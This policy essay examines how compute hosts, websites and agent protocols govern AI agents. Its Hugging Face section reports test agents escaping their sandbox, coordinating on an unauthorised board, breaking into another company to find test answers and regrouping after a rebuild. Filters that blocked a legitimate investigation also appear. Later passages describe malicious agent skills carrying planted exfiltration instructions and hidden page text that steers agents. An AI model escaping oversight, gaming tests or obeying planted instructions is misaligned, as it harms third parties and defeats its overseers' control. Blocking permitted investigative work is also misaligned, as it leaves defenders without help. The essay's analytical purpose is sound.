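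Article 16 of the Act requires hosts to provide a way to submit notices, but a notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A vague accusation therefore has less effect, which, at least in theory, protects customers from being removed just because a competitor accuses them.

The hosting rule gives a company some reason not to look for abuse. Article 7 weakens that reason, because a host doesn't lose its exemption merely by investigating voluntarily and in good faith. But whatever it finds still counts as knowledge, so a host that searches will have more decisions to make than one that waits for complaints.

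The exemption does not apply when the customer acts under the host's authority or control, so a host cannot use it for agents it runs itself. A model company may also struggle to claim it, because its own model writes the text the agent acts on.

American law depends less on what the company knows. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from most civil claims about other people's content, even after a complaint, but not from federal criminal law. It is unsettled whether Section 230 would cover damage that an agent did by acting rather than by publishing something. The bank's letter could therefore have different legal consequences in California and in Germany. A court order is harder to ignore anywhere, and the EU Act allows authorities to order even a carrier to stop an infringement.

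### Checking the customer instead

A host that doesn't want to judge conduct could check who its customers are and leave the rest to the police. This would be identity binding at the compute layer, and banks already do something similar.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, but only those using enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Most agents would fall far below that threshold. The draft rule's identity checks had no such threshold and covered even trial accounts, so they would apply to a foreigner who rented one small machine to run a shopping agent.

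The rule was still a proposal on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the training reports. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, which he left in place.

Verification is not neutral in every sense either. The draft treated foreign and domestic customers differently. It also allowed the department to exempt a host from the identity checks if it ran an adequate programme for deterring abuse, so a company could avoid identifying its customers by paying more attention to their activity. Even a rule that covered everyone would be harder on people who lack standard documents or have good reasons to hide their names.

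A determined criminal can also get past a simple check. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts may need the methods banks use for risky clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. A host might do that for a few customers who each spend millions, but not for everyone who rents a machine for an hour. Customers could also split their work among several hosts, as money launderers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

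Even a perfect check identifies only the account holder, who may not be the person responsible for the agent, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and datasets and to run applications. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

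The main intrusion began on the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true, but Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

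OpenAI was the agents' principal, developer and model provider, so no other company was better placed to watch them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. Laws that depend on a company's "knowledge" will face the same difficulty, because one employee may have seen something that the people with authority to act never heard about.

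Hugging Face, the victim, did better, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorted the company's security alerts, and several of them together pointed to an intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. But Hugging Face was examining its own systems, and a host has much less information about what happens inside a machine a customer has rented.

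Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a compute host in New York, and used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. If Modal had looked up the account holder, it would have found a victim of the agents, not OpenAI. Closing the account would have stopped the agents from using it, but it would also have punished the customer.

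Rules at the model layer did not work well either. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The Record reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations its models without the restrictive filters. This exception is probably sensible, but it makes the rule about conduct depend on who is asking, and a small host that nobody has vetted would still have its requests blocked.

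### What removal achieves

Hosts had been removing customers long before there were AI agents, and researchers have measured some of the results.

McColo was a web host in California whose customers included the operators of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. On November 11, 2008, after the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of this, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Security firms that filter email reported that spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once. The hijacked computers were still infected, but many had lost contact with the machines that controlled them. A few days later McColo briefly reconnected through another carrier, and one botnet's operators used the connection to move their control machines elsewhere. By late March 2009, spam counted by Google's email filtering service was back to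 its level before the disconnection.

This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, especially for the slow recovery, when new botnets were also growing. But the initial drop was so large and sudden that the disconnection almost certainly caused it.

Parler's removal had a less encouraging result. Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi, West and Watts, 2023) used browsing records from 112,705 people. For 996 of them, it compared changes in the habits of active Parler users with changes in a comparison group. While Parler was offline, its users became more likely to visit other fringe networks on a given day, by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers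 and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall.

Several companies stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment, in the months after Cloudflare blocked it in September 2022. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) tracked the forum's posts and web traffic and its members' move to Telegram. The forum was intermittently offline for several weeks, but then the campaigners against the forum lost interest and most of the users came back. Vu and colleagues consider the campaign a failure because the forum survived, but they also report that posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. That could be a considerable improvement for the people whom its members harassed. The researchers doubt that cutting off a forum's services can do much more unless somebody arrests or otherwise deters the people who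 maintain it.

Customers whom ordinary hosts reject can turn to companies that tolerate abuse, often called "bulletproof" hosts. Noroozian and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, studied the internal databases of one such company, MaxiDed, after police seized its servers. MaxiDed acted as a marketplace for machines from hundreds of legitimate hosts, so no single supplier could shut it down by refusing to deal with it. But its profit margins were so thin that a small increase in costs might have ruined it.

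Agents should move to other hosts and platforms too, probably faster than people do. Parler's users had to find another network and open accounts, whereas an agent's principal, or the agent itself, can copy the program to another host in minutes. OpenAI's agents recovered about as easily within the company's own network. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff removed credentials that the agents could misuse and rebuilt the internal service the agents had been using to reach the internet. This also erased the agents' message board. By July 8, the day the rebuild finished, the agents were back online and had a new board.

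The halving of activity on Kiwi Farms should not carry over to agents. Some of the forum's members presumably gave up because it had become a nuisance to find, or because they had lost the habit. A restarted agent does not lose interest. Its principal might give up, but only if restarting it costs more than it is worth. The Parler result also reflects people's desire for company and an audience, which an agent that tests stolen cards does not need.

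McColo's removal worked briefly because so many hijacked computers depended on one company. Agents may have a similar weak point, though it is probably a model rather than a machine. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven the attack, which stopped every agent that used it, wherever the agent's other programs were running. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the model to itself, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

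Thin margins should matter for agents too. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message may quit if his machines cost twice as much, though a spy agency will not. Agents also reduce one of the main obstacles to switching hosts, the time people spend setting everything up again.

A copied program may also lack what made the original useful, such as its saved work, logins, money and reputation with other services. Removing an agent is therefore more effective if the host or affected services also cancel its credentials, as Hugging Face did. It is least effective on permissionless compute, where there is no account to close.

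The threat of removal therefore deters some principals more than others. An established company will work hard to avoid a ban because it has a verified account, years of stored data and a good reputation to protect, but an anonymous customer with a prepaid card and a copy of his agent has little to lose.

### Mistakes, bystanders and appeals

The easiest way for a host to remove an agent is to close the customer's account. Heim and colleagues consider this "highly feasible" and note that hosts already do it widely. But a host can't currently remove one particular model from an account without looking at the customer's code or data. If a company runs its website, its payroll and a misbehaving agent on the same account, a host that can't tell them apart may shut down all three.

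The customer may also have little chance to object. Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice. Parler sued, but a judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. European customers have somewhat more protection. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, except in cases of deceptive mass advertising. But the Act's internal appeals and out-of-court settlement bodies apply only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Cloud companies serving as infrastructure generally fall outside that category because, under the Act, they do not themselves disseminate their customers' material to the public. A business whose host closes its account by mistake would therefore get an explanation, but it might have to go to court to get the account back.

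These are good objections to sudden and permanent bans, but a host has other options. Heim and colleagues suggest stopping only the suspicious job, reducing the customer's computing power or charging a fine. For an agent, the host could block the machine's outgoing connections and freeze it with its memory intact. It would immediately tell the customer what it had seen, have a person review the case within hours, and then restart the machine or close the account. An innocent principal might have to wait a few hours but would not lose the agent's work.

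The review takes a lot of staff time if the host relies on a poor detector. At ten minutes per case, the 5,090 flagged agents in the earlier example would take one employee about 106 eight-hour days. An employee with that workload would probably start approving the detector's decisions without much thought. Specific complaints with evidence, like the bank's letter, would give the host fewer and better cases to review, though usually after some of the harm had happened.

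The host should usually freeze the machine first and explain immediately afterwards. A day's notice before suspension is fair to a social network, but it gives an agent plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face spread through several of the company's systems in a weekend. The host might have to explain by telephone, since some principals let their agents read their email. For Modal's customer, a frozen application and a phone call would have stopped the intruders and revealed how they got in.

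## Do websites and agent platforms treat all agents alike?

A compute host that removes an agent loses a paying customer, whereas a website that turns one away may lose a sale but may also keep out a competitor. In the autumn of 2026, many large websites turned agents away, some by accident and others for reasons ranging from shared passwords to unpaid licence fees.

### Who blocked whom in autumn 2026

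Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that could send emails, book travel and shop. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20, Amazon began blocking the agent, and customers who used it to shop saw a popup about "an unauthorized AI agent" and the conditions of use they had accepted.

According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had never told it that Muse would visit, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of copying account data, and complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

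Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them, because Meta keeps them in secure storage. That would help prevent the model from leaking a password, but Amazon objected to Meta storing passwords at all. The complaint about personalisation concerns who decides what a shopper sees, so making Muse more secure would not settle it.

Some banks also block or restrict agents. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026) reports that on October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that outside agents could not log in to customers' accounts because this was "just too risky". The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, explained that some agents log in with a customer's credentials and read the screen to move money. He warned that customers who hand over their credentials might have to bear the losses, according to InternetUA's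 *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article. Charles Schwab also confirmed that it was blocking agents for security reasons. Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley blocks agents too, while Bank of America and Citi restrict them.

The banks still allow agents some access. JPMorgan lets customers share their data through open banking companies, which pass account information to other apps with the customer's permission. According to Mills, most banks have authorised read-only access for agents, which lets an agent see a balance but not spend it, or are moving towards it.

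Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to a report from The Verge quoted by Slashdot. If Yelp offers every developer the same terms, it treats them equally, but the effect is hardly neutral because Meta can afford a licence more easily than a student can. eBay forbids unauthorised agents from buying on a user's behalf and decides which ones to authorise.

It is less clear whether Delta deliberately blocks agents. The Verge reported that the airline was preventing them from booking tickets. But according to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no system for bookings through outside agents, and did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any.

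### Blocks that nobody ordered

Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop on its site, yet Muse ran into Walmart's checks for automated visitors. Walmart said it had not designed the checks to stop Muse, which is believable because it had no obvious reason to block its own partner. Users also reported that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, but failed visits are much weaker evidence of a policy than Amazon's popup, Schwab's confirmation and eBay's written rules.

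An ordinary bot filter slows or stops anything that behaves like a program, regardless of who made it, so in that sense it treats all agents alike. Favouritism begins when someone at the site decides which agents to exempt. Meta could presumably call Walmart and have its agent exempted, while a small developer might never find out whom to call.

A site can also benefit when its filter accidentally blocks a competitor's agent. It can leave the filter as it is and truthfully say that it never decided to block anyone. Outsiders could learn something about the site's intentions from how it responds to a complaint and whether it publishes a way to apply for an exemption.

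### Amazon v. Perplexity

When Amazon blocked Muse, it had spent ten months in a dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes the Assistant, an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, as Retail Insight Network reports. Perplexity argued that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

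The main law at issue was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the appeal depended on the meaning of "access", and therefore on how Comet works.

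Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any other browser does. When the customer asks the Assistant to find something, it takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

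On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. They reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They took accessing a computer to mean entering all or part of it. Perplexity received pictures and sent instructions, which did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The customer entered them, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's claim under a similar California law also failed because that law, though it may define access more broadly, still applies only to a person who causes the access.

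The CFAA is also a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favour. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent. They also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

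A 2016 decision by the same court had seemed to favour Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could revoke the access of Power Ventures, a company that brought people's social media accounts together in one place, even though the users had agreed to that access. The judges in 2026 treated Amazon's case differently because Perplexity's users reached Amazon through their own computers. Their decision may give AI developers some protection, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), but the judges' reasoning depends on where the software runs.

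It is odd for the right to use an agent to depend on this. Many agents run in browsers on their developers' computers, so the developer's machine contacts the shop, and a court could treat the developer as the visitor. The agent in the shoe example is an intermediate case. It runs in the cloud, but on a machine that the man rents and controls, so he would have a good argument that he is the visitor. The shop faces much the same risk in each case, and the customer may not know which arrangement he has. Developers now have a legal reason to put the browser on the customer's device, where no compute host can watch it.

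The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anybody. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as for damage its agent causes. HaystackID notes that an agent that acts more independently of its user might lead to a different result.

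Amazon can therefore still forbid its customers to use agents, block the agents it detects and probably close the accounts of customers who keep using them. This moves much of the legal risk from the developer to the shopper. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could even sue the users under the CFAA, now that a court has identified them as the people who access its computers. He worries that contracts could make ordinary browsing legally risky for anyone who doesn't first read each site's rules. He accepts that sites need some power to exclude visitors, if only to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim too much of it.

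On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin writes that it accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation is serious, because the court based its ruling on a description of that communication. The case was still unresolved in early November.

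Constantin observes that the new complaint and the block on Muse both rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon adapted to the August ruling within seven weeks. Its popup addressed the customer, who had agreed to Amazon's conditions, rather than Meta, which may never have agreed to them.

### What agents cost the sites

The sites have good reasons for some of these restrictions, and banks have the best ones. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the customer can return them, but a transfer to a thief may be impossible to reverse. A password also gives an agent far more access than most errands need. A customer who shares a bank password so that an agent can check a balance also lets it empty the account, because the bank designed its login for a person entitled to full use of the account.

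Many banks cannot tell whether an agent in an account is following its user's instructions. One executive told Mills that banks also struggle to distinguish agents that customers have authorised from agents that have broken in. Some banks had noticed agents phoning their call centres or apparently acting on their own. Most of these accounts come from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Still, a bank can reasonably block an obvious route to theft before any theft occurs.

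Narrower permissions would address much of this concern. In August 2026 the German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants could analyse a portfolio and prepare trades, which the customer had to approve. They could not make payments or withdraw money. Limits like these restrict agents without favouring any one developer, provided other developers can join on the same terms.

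Agents also make fraud harder for shops to detect. Shops look for signs of a stolen card in how a visitor types, moves the mouse or browses, and an agent removes most of those signs even when its principal is honest. Hong describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations, taking more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them.

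Cloudflare has made a broader version of this argument. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company lists 14 problems agents cause and says websites bear nearly all the burden. One difficulty is that a site sees the agent but not the person behind it. If a thousand people use the same shopping agent and one is testing stolen cards, the shop must either tolerate the thief or block all thousand. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits when websites worry about them, but the problem is real. Identification standards might let the shop block only the thief's account.

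Server load is a weaker argument against personal agents than against crawlers. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre write that AI crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, visit sites more deeply and intensively than older crawlers and bring in no advertising revenue. They cite Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots make up over half of web traffic, but they expect most of these bots to be crawlers and only some to be agents that a person supervises. An agent that opens thirty pages to buy a pair of shoes adds little load if its user would have opened twenty, but it becomes a burden if the user sends it back every ten minutes to check for a price drop.

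Agents also cost sites advertising revenue, which is a reason to charge them but not to call them dangerous. Yelp pays to store reviews and remove fake ones. If an agent reads the reviews and gives its principal a one-line answer, nobody sees an advertisement, so a licence fee is reasonable. Amazon still earns money when an agent buys something, but it could lose advertising revenue. It reported about $56 billion of that revenue for 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for a prominent place in its search results.

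### Are large platforms bound to fight agents?

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases a general theory on that kind of income. It defines a superplatform as the main gateway through which people reach other companies' products or information, such as Google for search or Amazon for shopping. The owner decides what visitors see and sells the best positions. It also records what visitors choose, which helps it sell more advertising.

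An agent threatens both sources of power. When the man shops for himself, he scrolls past sponsored shoes and may click on one. His agent can ignore them and go straight to the cheapest suitable pair in size 43. The agent's developer also learns what he wanted and what he bought, while the shop sees only what the agent looked at. Eventually, shoe companies might pay the developer for a recommendation instead of paying the shop for a sponsored listing. The agent would then become the gateway, and Lin and colleagues don't assume it would serve users better.

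They consider three ways a superplatform could respond. It could build its own agent, but an agent that works only on Amazon cannot book a taxi to match a flight. It could restrict or charge for its API, the official connection for other companies' programs, but an agent that clicks through the ordinary pages doesn't need one. It could also interfere with the pages themselves. Hidden text or a slightly altered image might make an agent scroll back and forth or choose a promoted product without any human visitor noticing.

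Lin and colleagues do not recommend that platforms try to mislead agents, and they explain why it would be difficult. The platform doesn't know which model it is trying to mislead or what task the agent has. The trick has to work on many different agents, remain invisible to people, and keep working after every redesign of the page.

"Compelled" in the paper's title is too strong, as its own replies to objections suggest. It accepts that agents and platforms can both gain, for example if an agent finds a product and passes the sale to the platform's checkout for a share of the revenue. It also describes covert interference as "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one". This leaves the more modest claim that a platform has a reason to restrict outside agents when they reduce its income or control and it gets too little in return.

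Amazon's conduct fits that claim. It sells a lot of advertising, and it complained openly that agents bypass its personalised pages. But it responded by blocking agents, which Lin and colleagues had thought unpromising because they expected platforms to have trouble detecting agents that imitate human clicks. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse did not identify itself. Users of Grok, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct's agent also reported trouble on Amazon. A platform that can block an agent openly has less need to trick it, but covert interference would be hard to notice, so we can't conclude that it never happens.

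Other companies welcomed agents. Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents. Gap and Sephora make their money mainly from the goods they sell, so an agent with a customer's card is almost a customer. Meta made the same point in its reply to the blocks, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026, The Verge). Shopify earns more when the shops on its network sell more, whether a person or an agent does the browsing.

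The theory is harder to apply to Walmart, which also sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, Sparky. Its market position may explain the difference. Many people start their online shopping at Amazon, and an agent that compares prices gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. Walmart has fewer such visitors to lose, and it may gain customers whose agents cannot access Amazon.

These partnerships also don't open the sites to every agent. Meta negotiated them for Muse, and a student with a home-made agent has no such agreement and may still fail Walmart's bot checks. If large developers make deals with large shops, the web could be convenient for most people but very unequal for agents.

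The theory does little to explain JPMorgan's decision, because the bank does not depend on showing advertisements to people checking their balance online. Security is a better explanation.

### Platforms built for agents

Two of the best-known services designed for agents left them alone at first but introduced moderation within weeks, even though such services have no human shoppers or advertising pages to protect.

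The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the social network Moltbook in January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while humans were welcome only to watch. An agent registered itself through an API, and its owner confirmed the connection by posting a code on X. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program for personal agents. Schlicht told NBC News that he left much of the site's management to his own agent, which welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and quietly hid accounts that abused the system.

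Within days, the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let anyone read and alter Moltbook's data, including the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. Only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was really a person with a simple script, and that it did not limit how many agents one person could register. Moltbook's rule of treating every account alike was therefore neutral between agents but not between their principals, since someone who registered a thousand agents had a thousand votes.

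Moltbook closed the security hole within hours of hearing about it. It later made agents solve arithmetic problems in garbled text before posting, which is easy for a language model but tedious for a human. It also began removing cryptocurrency posts unless a community's owner allowed them. Spam was probably one reason for both rules, since promoters had filled parts of the site with cryptocurrency advertisements.

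ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are folders of instructions and code that teach an OpenClaw agent a new task. At first, anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could publish a skill. In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. Nearly all of these came from one campaign. A typical malicious skill looked useful but asked the user to first install another program, which stole passwords.

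ClawHub responded by letting users report skills, and it automatically hid any skill that more than three people reported. A few days later it began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that looks for malicious software. ClawHub blocked the skills that VirusTotal flagged as malicious and put warnings on suspicious ones. OpenClaw's developers admitted that scanning would miss some attacks. A harmful skill may contain no unusual code, only a plain-English sentence telling the agent to send its owner's files to a stranger.

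The reporting rule is much like Buterin's example of a site that hides any post that five people flag. A competitor with four accounts could abuse the reporting rule to hide a good skill. A human reviewer could correct such mistakes, but only by using the kind of judgement that Buterin's rule tries to avoid.

Both sites gave up on neutrality after finding that ignoring conduct made the service worse for honest users, who had to deal with spam and stolen passwords. They were not trying to favour their own products, and their rules mostly preserved equal treatment, at least on paper.

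Meta bought Moltbook, a platform where agents meet, in March 2026 and launched its own agent, Muse, six months later. Meta could favour Muse on Moltbook, for instance with more prominent posts or looser limits, though ownership alone is no evidence that it has.

### When the owner has an agent of its own

Owning a rival agent or shop does not reliably predict whether a company blocks agents. Walmart has its own assistant but let Muse in, while JPMorgan blocked outside agents without a competing shopping assistant as a motive. The sample is also small, and journalists chose the cases because the companies were famous or the disputes were dramatic.

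Ownership seems to matter more to what an outside agent can do when a site refuses it. JPMorgan objects to agents that log in with a customer's password, but offers another way to get the customer's data. Amazon raised security objections too, but its spokesperson also told Bloomberg that outside applications should respect a company's decision about "whether or not to participate". Under that principle, Amazon could refuse Muse even if Muse identified itself and stopped storing passwords. Amazon's own assistant can help people shop there.

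Amazon also sends an agent to other companies' websites. Its Buy for Me feature lets customers buy brands' products from those sites without leaving Amazon. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking, and Amazon answered that they could opt out. Amazon can fairly say it holds Meta to the same standard, since it asked Meta to leave and Meta refused. But Amazon can less easily complain that Meta sent Muse in without telling it first.

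Meta has behaved similarly on WhatsApp, which it owns. From January 15, 2026, WhatsApp's terms for businesses barred general-purpose chatbots from other AI companies, while Meta AI remained in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained its systems. That may well have been true, but a limit on messages would have dealt with the strain without singling out competitors. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, before they took full effect.

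Both Amazon and Meta gave reasons that a company without a rival product might also give. Such reasons can be tested by seeing whether the company admits an outside agent that avoids the stated problem. Lin and colleagues similarly propose judging a restriction by whether it is narrowly aimed at a demonstrable risk or selectively hinders competitors while exempting the platform's own agent. Meta may soon provide a test case. It is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a protocol named Poppy that would let a business know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If Muse uses Poppy and keeps no Amazon passwords, Amazon will have to admit the agent or rely on its other reasons for excluding it.

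## Can an agent protocol be neutral once someone has to run it?

Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) on October 6, 2026, with partners including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. According to Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026), Shopify and Stripe had already joined a rival protocol that Visa runs. Anyone may read Poppy's rules and build on them, but an agent's access to a shop also depends on whoever writes the software and runs the services that implement those rules.

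### A standard, its software and its services

A company that adopts Poppy puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file identifies the company and lists the kinds of access an agent can ask for. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show a reservation only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* presents these levels of access as a compromise between blocking agents and letting them do everything their users can do. The guest can sign in on the hotel's own page and give the agent read-only access, so the agent doesn't need the password.

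The *specification* sets the file's address, its format and the order of messages. It cannot turn an agent away. Outsiders can write the *software* that implements it. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) announced code libraries for both agents and companies on October 12, three days after the first draft appeared. *Services* are the parts that somebody has to keep running, such as the hotel's sign-in page and the system that issues the agent a temporary pass. Whoever runs them can refuse or revoke a pass. Poppy leaves this to the companies, which can choose "which personal agents to allow". A hotel could therefore follow the specification fully and still admit only Muse.

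Incompatible versions of a protocol can also shut agents out by accident. Version 1.0 of Poppy came out on November 13. Shopify now publishes a Poppy file for every shop on its network, and Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on November 17, all four files were still in version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0 (*Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, 2026). A student who built an agent from the new specification could not have used them, though Muse presumably could. Shopify will probably update the files soon, but until then the student has to write software for version 0.4.

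### How an agent finds a tool

An agent can read a Poppy file only if it already knows the company's web address. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an official registry where software can look for servers. Suppose the shop in the shoe example offers a stock search through MCP. The search becomes available to the man's agent in five steps, and someone can refuse at each one.

1. The shop submits its server's name, description and address to the registry. It must first prove that it owns the name, for which the MCP Registry accepts a GitHub account, a domain name record or a check of the shop's website. The registry's maintainers can remove the entry later.
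2. Other directories copy the entry. Companies that make agents often run their own directories, and they can leave the shop out.
3. The man connects his agent to the server, or the agent's developer does it for him. An employer might allow only servers from an approved list.
4. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers. The server may demand a sign-in first. It then returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs.
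5. The language model reads the descriptions and chooses the stock search. The software sends the server the tool's name with the inputs, in this case size 43 and a limit of $100, and the server returns the matching shoes or an error.

A refusal by the server itself matters most. If the registry or a directory drops the shop, the man can still type in the server's address, as long as he knows it and his software lets him.

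Many companies also put a gateway between agents and servers. Until this year, a gateway often had to look inside each message to identify the request. The Model Context Protocol project's release notes (2026) say that a label outside the message now gives the type of request, which makes it easier to spread traffic over many machines. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) mentions a second label, for names. A gateway's operator can now let agents list a shop's tools but block every attempt to use one, without looking inside the messages. The engineers wanted to balance loads, but they also gave gateway operators more control, much as Clark and colleagues would have expected.

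Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that deal with one another as equals. If the man wants his shoes on Saturday, his agent might negotiate with a courier company's agent. It needs the courier's web address, which may come from the man, a search engine or a registry. It then reads the site's "agent card", a file at a standard location that lists what the courier's agent can do, where to send messages and how to sign in. The man's agent obtains a credential, sends the job and receives updates until the courier's agent finishes. The courier can refuse the credential or reject the job. It could also show a fuller card to agents it knows.

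### Who governs the protocols and what the registry removes

The Agentic AI Foundation has taken ownership of MCP, and the July 2026 revision was the first since then. Google gave A2A to that foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that A2A reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. A2A's founding partners include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Cisco and Salesforce. Sierra and Meta, by contrast, lead Poppy themselves. Poppy has more than 100 partners, now including OpenAI. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor sits on OpenAI's board, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page.

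A foundation makes it harder for one company to rewrite a standard in its own favour, which matters when the standard is as popular as MCP. Developers download MCP software more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). But the foundation does not run the shop's server or the courier's sign-in system, so its neutrality does not extend to them.

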